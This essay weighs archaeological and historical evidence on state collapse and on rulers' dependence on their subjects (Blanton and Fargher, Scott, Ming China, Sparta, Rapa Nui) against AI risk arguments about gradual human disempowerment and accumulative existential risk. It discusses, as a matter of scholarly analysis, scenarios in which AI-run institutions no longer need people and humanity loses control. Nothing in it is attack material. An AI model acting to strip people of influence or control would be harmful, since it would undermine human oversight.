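The age at which a state ended does not show why it ended. Kulveit and colleagues propose that states relied on people and so eventually collapsed if they failed to meet those people's basic needs. This dependence claim holds only if three things are true. Rulers who relied on their subjects must have treated them better than other rulers did. Subjects who were badly treated must have been able to leave, or to stop working, paying and fighting. And states that lost their people's cooperation must have broken down as a result. The evidence for the first is fairly good, but it is weaker for the second and weakest for the third.

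### Did rulers who needed taxpayers treat them better?

The political scientist Margaret Levi argued, mainly from European history, that taxpayers can bargain with a ruler who has little other income. In *Collective Action in the Evolution of Pre-Modern States*, the anthropologists Blanton and Fargher (2009) tested her idea on 30 states from around the world, including Athens, Ming China, the Inca Empire and ten sub-Saharan African states.

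Blanton and Fargher sorted the states by their main source of revenue. "Internal" revenue came from the general population, as taxes on harvests, crafts and markets or as labour owed to the state. "External" revenue came from sources the ruler controlled directly, such as royal estates, conquered territory, trade monopolies and palace slaves. Fourteen states relied mainly on external revenue, nine on internal revenue, and seven on a roughly equal mixture. The mixed states resembled the tax-funded ones, so Blanton and Fargher combined the two groups.

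They then gave each state ten scores for public goods such as roads, water supplies, public safety and food relief. Roads, for example, got separate scores near the capital, further out and at the edges of the state. They also scored how well the administration handled complaints and punished corrupt officials, and how far anybody could restrain the ruler, such as by impeachment.

| Average score | Possible range | External revenue | Internal or mixed revenue | Correlation with revenue source |
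|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 10–30 | 13.2 | 20.1 | 0.79 |
| Quality of administration | 5–15 | 8 | 11 | 0.61 |
| Control over the ruler | 6–18 | 8.7 | 11.4 | 0.44 |

Squaring the correlations shows that the source of revenue is associated with 62 per cent of the differences between states in public goods, but only 19 per cent of the differences in control over the ruler. Rulers who needed taxpayers therefore provided roads and granaries much more reliably than they accepted limits on their power. Half of the 16 states with internal or mixed revenue scored below 10 for control over the ruler. Tibet relied mainly on taxes and scored 19.5 for public goods, but it scored 6 for control, the lowest possible. Prussia would fit this pattern, since its kings schooled their subjects long before they let them vote.

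The correlations don't show whether tax revenue led to good government or the reverse. A state with good roads and honest officials can collect taxes more easily, so good government may have produced the tax revenue. The same two researchers scored both the revenue and the public goods, so their expectations could have affected the results.

A more basic problem with using this study to test the dependence claim is that external revenue also required human work. Somebody had to farm the royal estates and dig in the royal mines. A king who relied on slaves needed them as much as another king needed his taxpayers, but he did not need the slaves' consent. Blanton and Fargher's comparison is therefore evidence that people fared better when they could bargain, but not that being needed by a ruler was enough.

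A larger follow-up, *The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time* (Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues, 2026), found a closer link between revenue and political power. It scored 40 cases for autocracy using 27 indicators, many of which archaeologists can look for in ruins, such as monuments to individual rulers or a palace more than five times the size of an average house. Reliance on external revenue accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in autocracy, while population size accounted for 11 per cent.

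Some of the indicators are debatable, such as counting a round meeting room as more democratic than a rectangular one. The 40 cases also come from only 31 places, with Rome appearing seven times at different dates, and the same specialist scored both the autocracy and the finances of each case. But the result agrees with the earlier one and makes it harder to argue that large states had to be autocratic. The study does not test whether any of these states fell because of how they treated people.

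In the opinion article *Vicious Cycles*, Gary Feinman (2026), an archaeologist at the Field Museum in Chicago, argues that when rulers have their own income, ordinary people have less bargaining power because the state can fund itself without them. This extends the argument about rentier states back by several thousand years. Feinman adds that economics does not mechanically determine politics.

### Could people leave?

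A farmer who could not bargain with a king might still be able to leave. In *Against the Grain* (2017), the political scientist James C. Scott describes such departures as a constant problem for the first states of Mesopotamia, mainly between 4000 and 2000 BC. Land was plentiful and workers were scarce, so a king's wealth consisted largely of people. His subjects could escape taxes, conscription and epidemics by leaving to herd animals or forage. Some left even in normal times, and many more left after a crop failure, a heavy tax or a war. Babylonian law codes dealt at length with runaways.

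Needing people did not necessarily make kings kinder. Suppose a king takes three sacks of grain a year from each of 1,000 households, and they are about to leave. He can persuade them to stay by cutting the tax to two sacks, which would leave him with 2,000. Or he can keep taking three and spend 500 sacks on guards to stop them from leaving, which would leave him with 2,500. He does better by using force as long as the guards cost less than 1,000 sacks a year.

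According to Scott, early kings often used force to replace subjects who had died or fled. They fought wars mainly to capture people, bought slaves, and moved whole communities closer to the capital. People who fled did not always find refuge outside the state. *The rise of agricultural states came at a big cost*, a Science News review of Scott's book, notes that herders hired themselves out to catch runaway slaves and put down revolts. The reviewer thought Scott should have looked more closely at the drawbacks of life outside states.

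Leaving also became harder as empty land ran out. Scott takes this point from the economist Ester Boserup, who argued that once rulers controlled all the land, they no longer needed to hold farmers in bondage, because a farmer with nowhere else to plant had to accept their terms. People's ability to leave therefore probably constrained the kings of early city-states more than it constrained most later rulers.

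Scott calls himself an amateur in this field and describes the larger conclusions of his book as "provocations". Blanton and Fargher tried to measure exit more systematically. They spent considerable time coding how easily people could leave each of their 30 states, but left the results out of their analysis because the results were too mixed and hard to interpret.

Maya farmers may have moved away from their cities when the rains improved. This is one of the better archaeological candidates for exit, though it is uncertain where they went.

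### Did losing people bring states down?

Scott suggests how a state could destroy itself by taking too much grain from its people. Hauling grain overland was so expensive that an early king could rarely collect it from more than about 48 kilometres away. In an emergency he took more from the villages nearest the capital, which were also the ones he needed most. His officials knew little about the size of each harvest. A family that normally grew 12 sacks and needed six to live on could pay three in tax. If the harvest fell to eight and the collector still took three, the family was one sack short and had a good reason to flee.

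This is plausible, but two of Scott's own examples show how hard it is to establish that flight caused a collapse. After a plague in the 1320s BC, Egyptian farmers resisted taxes and deserted their fields, and unpaid soldiers became bandits. Yet Egypt recovered well enough to fight the Hittites at Kadesh about fifty years later. In 413 BC, slaves deserted Athens and foreign conscripts went home because the Athenian campaign against Syracuse was already failing, so their departure was at least partly a result of Athens's weakness.

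*Moral Collapse and State Failure* (Blanton, Feinman and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to testing this directly. It returns to the same 30 states and compares how long each kept its main policies in place. Well-governed states kept theirs for 166 years on average and more authoritarian ones for 152, a difference small enough to be chance. The authoritarian states had more tax revolts, violent factional disputes and succession crises. Their people seem to have resisted more often, but this did not make the states fall noticeably sooner.

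That counts against any claim that bad treatment reliably brought states down. It counts less against a narrower claim about states that depended on taxpayers, because the authoritarian states mostly had other income. ClassiCult also reports some evidence on the other side, from a study of 24 ancient Mexican cities which found that collective government helped societies last longer.

The 2020 team examined in detail how four well-governed states failed: Ming China, Mughal India, the Roman Empire and Venice. Each lived largely on what its people produced. In the team's account, leaders broke the principles on which public cooperation rested. People then lost confidence and became less willing to pay, so revenue fell and services decayed, which reduced confidence further.

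Ming China fits the dependence claim best. Its early emperors funded thousands of schools, kept village granaries against famine and gave people a way to complain about officials. The Chia-ching emperor, who reigned until 1566, neglected the government for Taoist ritual and alchemy. The later Wan-li emperor used palace eunuchs to extract money illegally. (He ruled from 1572 to 1620, though the study gives 1567–1572.) Flood control and policing then deteriorated, farming collapsed in places, and rebellions spread before the Manchus invaded.

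The other three cases fit the dependence claim less well, because the leaders' offences had little to do with basic needs. The Mughal emperor Aurangzeb abandoned religious neutrality and taxed Hindus more heavily than Muslims. The Roman emperor Commodus preferred fighting as a gladiator to governing. In the 1620s, Venice's governing council failed to punish the family of the doge, its head of state, for breaking the rules on business and church offices. The worst hardship mostly came after these governments had weakened, but the claim requires it to come first.

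| State | When its leaders began to fail | What happened later | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ming China | By the 1520s | The dynasty fell in 1644 | About 120 years |
| Mughal India | 1650s | The empire could not stop the East India Company by about 1750 | About 100 years |
| Rome | 180 | Civil war in 193; the western empire ended in 476 | 13 years to the civil war, nearly 300 to the end |
| Venice | 1620s | The republic surrendered to Napoleon in 1797 | About 170 years |

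With gaps this long, other causes had plenty of time to act. In *Political Collapse*, Blanton, Feinman and colleagues (2024) could not identify any outside cause of the four collapses, such as drought or an epidemic. But Scott mentions a disease that may have killed a quarter or more of Rome's population after soldiers brought it home in 166, fourteen years before Commodus became sole emperor. According to the 2020 study itself, Venice suffered epidemics and lost much of its trade to the Atlantic. Northern China had a severe drought in the last years of the Ming.

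The team also chose these four states because bad leadership seemed to be the main cause of their decline. To show that it was, the team would need to compare them with well-governed states that survived leaders who behaved just as badly. The four histories show that a loss of public cooperation can weaken a state, but not how often it does or whether it could have caused these declines by itself.

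### Who paid when a state fell?

The most surprising result of the 2020 study is that well-governed states generally had more severe collapses. The team separated "major" declines, with widespread political, economic and farming collapse and population loss, from "minor" ones, in which the regime ended but most people's lives changed little. Most of the states that scored higher for good government had major declines, while minor ones were more common among the authoritarian states.

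The comparison covers only 19 states. If there were no real difference between the two kinds, a gap this large would still appear by chance about one time in 25. The team says it can't fully explain the pattern, but suggests that good government had connected people through roads, markets and specialised trades, and they suffered when those connections broke. People under an autocrat had always needed to organise their own defence against hunger and crime. Feinman said in the Field Museum's *When good governments go bad* (2020) that when such a regime falls, there may be a new leader or capital, but "it doesn't permeate all the way down into people's lives".

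If the pattern is real, the people most able to withdraw cooperation were also the people most harmed by doing so. For example, a Ming taxpayer who stopped paying her taxes helped empty the granary that would have fed her in the next famine.

Scott is more optimistic. In *Praising Collapse*, a section of his book, he argues that people could abandon a state centre with little or no loss of life, and that some may have experienced it "as an emancipation". He does not deny that life outside the state could be violent. Both views can be right, depending on what each state had provided. Farmers are better off if they lose only a tax collector, but may not be if they also lose their market and flood defences.

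Skeletons are a more direct measure of living conditions. Adults who ate well and avoided serious illness as children tend to be taller, so Kemp's point that people in the Mediterranean grew taller after Rome's decline is evidence that conditions improved. It does not show that freedom from Rome was the reason. Newcomers may already have been taller. A smaller population also has more land per person, which can improve diets even if the government survives. For example, English labourers' wages rose after the Black Death, though the crown did not fall.

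Cemeteries can also mislead because they leave out many of the people who suffered most. Suppose a region has 500 poor adults who average 160 centimetres in height and 500 richer ones who average 170, for an overall average of 165. Famine then kills or drives out 300 of the poor, and nobody buries the dead where archaeologists will find them. The average height of the remaining 700 is about 167. Their skeletons would make it look as if life had improved, though nobody had grown taller and nearly a third of the population had gone.

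People who successfully escaped states are also hard to trace. The LSE Review of Books (2017), discussing Scott, points out that those who lived outside states left little record of what they did or thought. Herders who live in tents leave much less behind than palace clerks do, regardless of which group lives better.

Houses and household goods often suggest worse living conditions than bones do. Ward-Perkins, the historian who objected to calling the end of Rome a transformation, stressed that good pottery and tiled roofs became much rarer across large parts of the former western empire. A family could have eaten more meat than its grandparents did but lived in a worse house.

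It is still unclear whether Greeks lived better after the palaces fell. Rich tombs became rarer, but plain graves could mean either that people had become more equal or that nearly everyone was poor. Many Athenians also began to cremate their dead in the eleventh century BC, and height is hard to estimate from burnt bones. Even clear proof that Greeks lived better would not show that they had brought the palaces down.

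### Rulers who relied on force

Slavery is the strongest evidence against the idea that being needed protects people. According to Big Think, Scott cites research that three-quarters of humanity lived in some form of bondage until 1800. That estimate depends on a broad definition of bondage, but even a much lower figure would mean that rulers and landowners could rely on people for centuries while giving them almost no say.

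Sparta's citizens could not have lived as full-time soldiers without the helots, an unfree population who farmed for them. The citizens feared the helots because they needed them and were outnumbered by them. According to ancient writers, Sparta declared war on the helots every year so that a citizen could kill one without religious guilt. Sparta held the helots of Messenia, its most important conquest, for about three centuries. Helots had revolted before, but the system in Messenia ended only when a Theban army invaded and freed the helots there in 369 BC.

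Caribbean sugar planters needed labour but could replace any particular worker. Slave ships landed more than two million captive Africans in Britain's Caribbean colonies, though traders sold some of them on elsewhere. When Britain abolished slavery in 1834, only about 670,000 enslaved people lived there. On many plantations deaths outnumbered births for generations, and the owners bought more people to replace those who died. While the slave trade kept supplying workers, the sugar economy did not collapse from failing them.

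The enslaved people of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, destroyed the system that exploited them. They revolted in 1791, defeated the armies sent to stop them, and won independence in 1804. This case supports the dependence claim as clearly as any could, since the French colony could not exist without their labour. But the war lasted more than a decade and killed well over 100,000 people. France survived the loss of the colony, and slavery continued in Brazil until 1888.

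A defender of the dependence claim could reply that even slave owners had to feed the people they wanted to keep. This dependence secured little more than survival, and not even that wherever replacing people was cheaper than keeping them alive. Being needed helped people most when they could also refuse, either because they had somewhere to go or because forcing them would have taken more resources than the ruler could spare.

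Rulers' dependence on their people did limit them, then, but only weakly. It was associated with better public services far more reliably than with control over the ruler, and it did not clearly make bad governments shorter-lived. Where a loss of cooperation does seem to have helped bring down a state, the process usually took a century or more, and ordinary people suffered much of the harm. In the Ming case, it took 122 years, counting from the start of the Chia-ching reign in 1522 to the dynasty's fall in 1644.

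## Do the AI arguments survive the revised archaeology?

The Ming dynasty took more than a century to fail, but its decline was very different from gradual disempowerment because the government lost its own power along with its people's cooperation. Revised accounts of the Maya and the Bronze Age also describe a slow decline instead of a sudden fall. This slowness doesn't itself support the AI argument, which uses "gradual" in a different sense.

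### Two meanings of "gradual"

When archaeologists call a collapse gradual, they mean that institutions decayed slowly. Maya kings stopped putting up monuments in one city after another, for example, and Egypt took about half a century to lose the southern Levant. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a process in which the economy grows and the state becomes more capable while people lose their influence over both.

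A historian could score a state every fifty years on its capacity to do things such as collect taxes, repair roads and field an army, and on how much ordinary people influence what it does. In a slow collapse, capacity might fall from 80 to 20 over two centuries. In gradual disempowerment, capacity might rise from 80 to 200 while influence falls from 40 to 5. Evidence that a state lost its capacity over two centuries, instead of twenty years, doesn't show how much influence its people had.

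Ordinary people may even gain from a state's decay. In a 2019 Aeon essay, Luke Kemp noted that tombs outside the elite became richer and more common in Egypt's First Intermediate Period, after central government had broken down. Richer tombs don't show that people gained political influence, but they suggest that some did better once the pharaohs had lost control. Weak rulers also tend to need more local help than strong ones do, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to reduce rulers' need for human help.

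Kasirzadeh proposes a third pattern, a slow weakening, possibly with partial recoveries, that ends in an abrupt collapse. The upper Belize River valley, where a long decline ended in a population crash, fits this pattern fairly well. But many of the revised accounts have no abrupt ending, so they fit her hypothesis poorly too.

Confusing these patterns could lead to the wrong remedies. Chin, who merges Kasirzadeh's idea with gradual disempowerment, recommends meeting people's social and economic needs. But a state that no longer needed its citizens could pay every household a generous income and still ignore what they wanted. Spare power stations would likewise help against cascading blackouts but wouldn't give anyone more influence.

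### What is left of each argument

Some of the arguments lose much more than others when we replace the outdated history:

| Argument and its historical premise | Evidence it needs | What the revised record says | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment: institutions that failed people eventually broke down because they relied on them | States that failed their people first, then fell because those people stopped cooperating | A few plausible cases, usually over a century or more; many harsh states lasted | The mechanisms by which people could lose influence, but not a firm historical limit on bad treatment |
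| Accumulative AI existential risk: a weakened society can collapse for good | Cascades from which nobody recovered | Limited cascades at most around 1200 BC, with recovery or successor states in many places | The build-up and the trigger; permanence needs modern evidence |
| Polycrisis: elites who are shielded from harm fail to act | Rulers who stayed comfortable while their subjects suffered | Little direct evidence; Maya nobles were among the first to lose power in some cities | Nearly all of it, since present-day examples can replace the Maya kings |
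| The 2022 forecast: empires last about 250 years | A risk of ending that rises steeply near that age | No study finds such a rise | Claims about AI and social media, without historical odds |
| *Goliath's Curse*: inequality makes states fragile | A comparison with unequal states that lasted | Inequality was common almost everywhere | A plausible theory, and a separate case that a modern fall would be worse |
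| Easter Island as a model of the AI race: people knowingly ruined a shared resource | Deliberate overuse, then a crash before 1722 | Rats share the blame, and DNA makes a huge crash very unlikely | The game theory, if it fits AI companies' real incentives |

The revised archaeology weakens the 2022 forecast the most. Its effect on the gradual disempowerment argument is harder to judge. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would remove a limit on how badly institutions can treat people. If that limit was always loose, as three centuries of Spartan rule over the Messenian helots suggest, AI would remove less protection than they suppose.

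However, modern states may depend on their people much more than ancient ones did. A Hittite king needed grain, labourers and soldiers, while a modern government also needs nurses, engineers and millions of salaried taxpayers, most of whom it had to educate first. The ancient record could therefore understate how much protection people now have, and how much they could lose.

### Two readings of human resilience

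People lived among the ruins of Aké for centuries after its rulers fell, and the small town of Çadır Höyük outlasted the nearby Hittite capital. These cases don't show that humans are very hard to disempower, because the survivors outlived the institutions that had ruled them. Under gradual disempowerment, the institutions stay and grow stronger, so people have no abandoned centers to resettle.

A pessimist could make a better argument, that people were resilient only because rulers needed them and they could leave, and that AI may end both conditions. But this argument combines two kinds of protection that worked in different circumstances. The families at Aké survived after its government had gone, when no king needed them, because they had land and knew how to farm it.

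Take a household that grows ten sacks of grain on a king's land. It needs four to stay alive and fit for work, and it could grow six for itself in the forest. If we ignore the cost of guards, the household ends up with:

| | The household can leave | The household cannot leave |
|---|---|---|
| The king needs its work | At least 6 sacks | At least 4 sacks |
| The king does not need its work | 6 sacks, in the forest | Whatever the king chooses to give |

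Sparta's citizens needed the helots but did not let them leave. Farmers in early Mesopotamia were often in a stronger position, because they could run away from a king who was short of workers. Families who farmed the Maya forest after the kings had gone lived on what they grew. People are most vulnerable when their ruler does not need them and they have nowhere to go.

AI would directly affect only whether the king needs the household. It could indirectly make leaving harder, through better surveillance or competition for land, but most people lost the option of leaving for the forest long before AI. More than half of humanity now lives in towns and cities, and few city-dwellers could feed themselves from woodland. They can still move to another country or employer, but that helps only if the new one treats people better.

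The example also leaves out votes, courts and property rights. Ordinary people had almost no control over their governments for most of history, as Wiblin wrote when introducing his interview with Duvenaud. Ancient collapses therefore provide little evidence about whether democratic rights would survive in a state that no longer needed its citizens.

In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, a commenter objected that the argument put too much weight on work. The commenter said that the powerful had always needed the labour of the masses and had usually treated them very badly. The commenter thought this changed only when firearms made mass armies worthwhile, so the danger will come when AI weapons make those armies useless. Kulveit replied that one kind of power can be used to gain another. For example, a state that does not depend on taxes can hire mercenaries to control its people. He added that modern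 armies could already crush much larger crowds, and that economic power and culture help to restrain them.

The commenter is right that needing people's labour did not make rulers kind, but firearms do not fully explain the change. In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, landlords across much of eastern Europe tightened their hold on serfs while armies there were adopting guns. But if people's protection today comes from mass armies or industrial economies, we can learn very little about its strength from the Maya and the Hittites, who had neither.

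### Would a modern collapse be permanent?

The institutions do fail in Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, so past collapses are more relevant to it. She answers the objection that no earlier collapse was permanent by pointing to how closely connected the modern world is. Her example is Covid-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains around the world.

Connections between regions can make a worldwide collapse much more likely without raising the risk for any single region. Suppose a crisis gives each of ten regions a 20 per cent chance of collapse. If the regions are independent, the chance that all ten collapse is about one in ten million. If they are so closely linked that either all collapse or none do, the chance is 20 per cent. The real world is somewhere in between, but because the global risk depends so heavily on how linked the regions are, a long record of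 regional collapses may be a poor guide to it.

Kasirzadeh's argument does not explain why a global collapse would be permanent. Covid-19 spread through global connections, but scientists used the same connections to share the virus's genome, and companies used them to ship vaccines. Similarly, the Phoenician trading ports were among the places that did best after the Bronze Age palaces fell. Kasirzadeh also mentions a weaker version of her hypothesis, in which accumulating harms cause a catastrophe that need not be existential, and past recoveries are no objection to that version.

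Kemp's essay gives several reasons why recovery might now be harder. He had already accepted much of the revised history in 2019. He described the Maya collapse as a three-century process in which some areas flourished, and he rejected the ecocide thesis, though he went too far in saying that the Rapanui lived sustainably until the nineteenth century. He worries that people today are less able to cope without a state than people in those earlier societies were.

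Kemp's main example is the New York blackout of July 1977, when rioters and looters injured 550 police officers and police arrested 4,500 looters. He writes that most New Yorkers would hardly have noticed a loss of electricity in 1877. The comparison shows how dependent the city had become on electricity, but not that blackouts normally lead to disorder. Kemp partly blames the disorder on the economic troubles of the 1970s, and the much larger blackout of 2003 caused far less looting in New York. Power also returned within about a day in 1977, so the episode isn't evidence of what a permanent loss would do.

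Kemp also argues that people in industrial societies lack basic survival skills, and that groups and institutions now hold much of the knowledge that individuals used to have. The end of Mycenaean Greece supports part of this. The Linear B script disappeared with the palace clerks, while farming survived because almost everyone knew how to do it. Making advanced computer chips may be as vulnerable as Linear B was, since only a few companies can do it, but reading is not, because billions of people can read and they have an enormous number of books. A modern society that collapsed might therefore lose its most advanced industries for a long time without losing the means to rebuild them.

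His argument about weapons is stronger. The Soviet Union had 39,000 nuclear weapons when it fell, and Maya kings had nothing comparable to leave behind. Such weapons are a reason to fear a modern collapse, regardless of how badly ancient ones turned out.

Dependence on infrastructure matters even if nothing collapses. People who cannot live without electricity, water or digital payments cannot easily defy whoever controls these services. In the 2019 essay, this dependence is a reason to fear that the systems will break, but it is equally a reason to care who runs them while they work.

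### Can cases this old tell us anything about AI?

In *Inspirational Collapses?* (Resilience, 2026), Jem Bendell, a former professor of sustainability leadership, and the philosopher Rupert Read call the record of past collapses "too contingent, context-bound, and selectively-preserved" to yield reliable forecasts for our own time. They would rather ask historians how some societies softened a collapse.

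They suggest three cases: the Byzantine Empire after the seventh century, the Maya, and western Europe after Rome. The common theme they draw is "elite loss and popular survival", in which cultures outlasted their ruling classes. They admit that they are not historians and made no methodical study. They also set out to find soft landings, so finding some is unsurprising. The record is too patchy to support predictions of either disaster or survival.

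Rapa Nui in the 1860s is one exception to their theme. According to Gonschor (2011), in *Facing Land Challenges in Rapa Nui (Easter Island)*, Peruvian slave raiders wiped out almost the entire ruling class. But most ordinary islanders also died or left within fifteen years.

The Byzantine case runs in the opposite direction from gradual disempowerment. Bendell and Read describe how the empire, after losing territory and revenue, gave soldiers land and relied on them to defend it. The struggling state came to depend more on its people, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect a state growing rich on AI to depend on its people less.

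Bendell and Read are right about forecasts, but historical cases have other uses. A single well-documented case can refute a claim that something always or never happens. Sparta, for example, refutes the idea that a state that badly mistreats the people it needs must soon fall. A case can also show that a process is possible, even if we don't know how often it occurs.

The harder problem is that every state so far has needed people. Applying Blanton and Fargher's findings about taxpayers and public goods to a state that needs almost nobody assumes that the pattern continues far beyond any case they studied. It might, but the state could also suddenly treat people much worse once no workers were essential, or keep treating them decently because of laws and habits.

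### Would people fight back?

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks the gradual scenarios leave out most of what people do when a new technology threatens them. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), he criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for treating technology as the main force in history. He writes that their scenarios include feedback that makes each problem worse, but no negative feedback, in which a problem provokes a response that limits it.

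Jedlička argues that people's reactions depend on what they believe is happening. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Fear of AI could likewise change the future people fear. He calls this a "social singularity", the point at which reactions to an expected AI breakthrough become strong enough to redirect the technology before the breakthrough comes.

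He expects those reactions to include conflict. Some people will depend on the AI industry for income and defend it, while others who have lost jobs or freedom may organise against it. He also doubts that AI will spread evenly around the world. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese government controls companies more tightly, so these societies may develop differently.

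Part of this criticism is unfair to Kasirzadeh. Her 2040 scenario ends in riots and wars, and she describes citizens who resist surveillance and provoke their governments into more of it. In a footnote she also lists an open question about when negative feedback can no longer contain a crisis. She does include conflict, but in her account it only makes matters worse. Jedlička acknowledges that Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolt, but he objects that they do so only briefly and assume that automated security forces would suppress it.

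Jedlička's historical examples are better evidence that people resist than that resistance works. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, did not stop the mechanisation of their trade. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the government sent thousands of soldiers. Farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s had more effect, since some farmers put off using the machines for years. He concedes that the direct impact of both movements was often short-lived.

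All these protesters also lived in societies that still needed workers, and the governments that suppressed them needed human soldiers. If AI ends both needs, past revolts may give too hopeful a picture. The best answer is that resistance can begin earlier. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won rules on the use of AI while studios still needed them. If people act on what they expect AI to do, as Jedlička predicts, they would still have the power that comes from being needed.

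Whether people would act in time depends on how the early stages feel. In the long, pleasant phase that Duvenaud thinks possible, few would riot merely because their share of a growing economy was falling. Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest erupted without warning. He also says that a failed uprising might strengthen the existing order, and that humanity could permanently lose control of AI even without a conflict.

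Kulveit and his co-authors do not appear to have published a reply. The closest is Kulveit's earlier criticism of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work and argues that this is inevitable. He objected that "complete technological determinism" denies human agency and ignores the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together. He described a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who make human labour worthless. One commenter thought the people building coordination tools had almost no chance of winning.

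Kulveit does not think the outcome is fixed. His paper describes what competition would do if nobody managed to stop it, which is a useful warning even if somebody does. But the probability of that outcome depends on how likely people are to intervene successfully, which neither he nor Jedlička has estimated.

One commenter in the same discussion cited China's silk monopoly as evidence that people can control a technology. China kept silk-making from spreading west for centuries, although foreigners had strong reasons to want it. But China profited from the secret, so this is weak evidence that a country would give up a profitable technology for the common good.

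### The Rapa Nui sheep ranch as an analogy

Rapa Nui's sheep ranch resembles gradual disempowerment more closely than any of the collapses do. The comparison seems new, so neither historians of the island nor writers on AI have had a chance to criticise it.

The ranch matters for the analogy because it kept running for decades while the islanders had almost no say in it. Gonschor calls the island under the ranch a "company state". From 1895 the manager was also the Chilean government's representative, so islanders with a complaint about the company had no independent official to take it to. Delsing, in *Colonialism and Resistance in Rapa Nui*, adds that the colonial administrators abolished the office of ariki, or chief, in 1902 and appointed an islander they could manipulate. The Rapanui continued to choose their own chiefs.

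The business did not depend on particular owners either, and failing the islanders did not end it. Williamson, Balfour sold all its shares to a Chilean firm in 1944, according to *Isla de Pascua e Isla Grande de Tierra del Fuego*, and the Chilean navy took over the ranch in 1953.

The ranch also left the islanders some of what they needed to live. Foerster writes that they bred cattle and horses on about 2,000 hectares around Hanga Roa, while the sheep grazed 14,000. From 1926 the navy also gave some islanders five-hectare plots. The islanders controlled about an eighth of the land and their numbers grew, so in Kulveit and colleagues' terms this was closer to relative than to absolute disempowerment.

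Their experience also bears on Wiblin's hope that people would negotiate a protected share of the Earth before machines became too powerful. The islanders had an agreement, but it gave them little protection when Chile could decide what it meant. Their chiefs signed it with Chile in 1888 in two languages. The Spanish version gave Chile full sovereignty for ever, while the Rapanui version only made it a "friend of the land". Gonschor recounts that the islanders' ariki handed the Chilean officer a bunch of grass and put a handful of soil in his own pocket, to show that he was granting only the use of the land. In 1933 Chile registered the whole island as state property without telling its inhabitants.

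The analogy has serious limits. Raiders and disease had destroyed the islanders' society before outsiders took the land, partly by force. The islanders did not slowly lose control of an institution that had once served them, so the ranch is evidence about what life without influence can be like, but not about how a prosperous democracy might reach that condition. The ranch's owners and customers were also human, so it is not evidence of how machines would treat people.

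The company relied on some of the islanders' labour. Rapanui men earned menial wages building the wall that confined them, according to The Atavist Magazine's *‘We Wish to Be Able to Sing’*. Gonschor cites a description of the islanders' conditions as close to slavery. If the ranch relied on their work more than the number of sheep suggests, it would be another case of rulers who needed people and treated them badly. Wage records could settle this, if enough survive.

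The enclosures, in which English landowners fenced off common land, better match the beginning of gradual disempowerment. Trinity College Dublin's *We are in a digital version of the enclosures* compares those landowners to today's technology companies. The enclosures were mostly legal, the country was growing richer, and the commoners did not get their land back. But farmers and factory owners still needed the commoners as workers. The ranch is closer to the later stage, when those in charge need very few of the people they control.

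None of this depends on what happened on Rapa Nui before 1722. Delsing repeats the older story that deforestation and overpopulation ruined the island's society, yet her account of the ranch largely agrees with Gonschor's.

The first of the islanders' two main protest movements failed. In 1914 they sent the manager a letter saying that the company had paid nothing for their land, and later killed 56 of its cattle in a single day, but there were only about 250 islanders. The second movement, in 1964, forced Chile to end military rule, and the islanders gained citizenship and an elected mayor two years later.

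The second movement may have succeeded partly because Chile was by then a democracy whose government had reasons to avoid a scandal. If so, the islanders benefited from having somebody outside the company state to appeal to. People might have no such outsider if AI-run institutions covered the whole world. Even this success was incomplete, since the Chilean government still controlled about 75 per cent of the island when Gonschor wrote in 2011.
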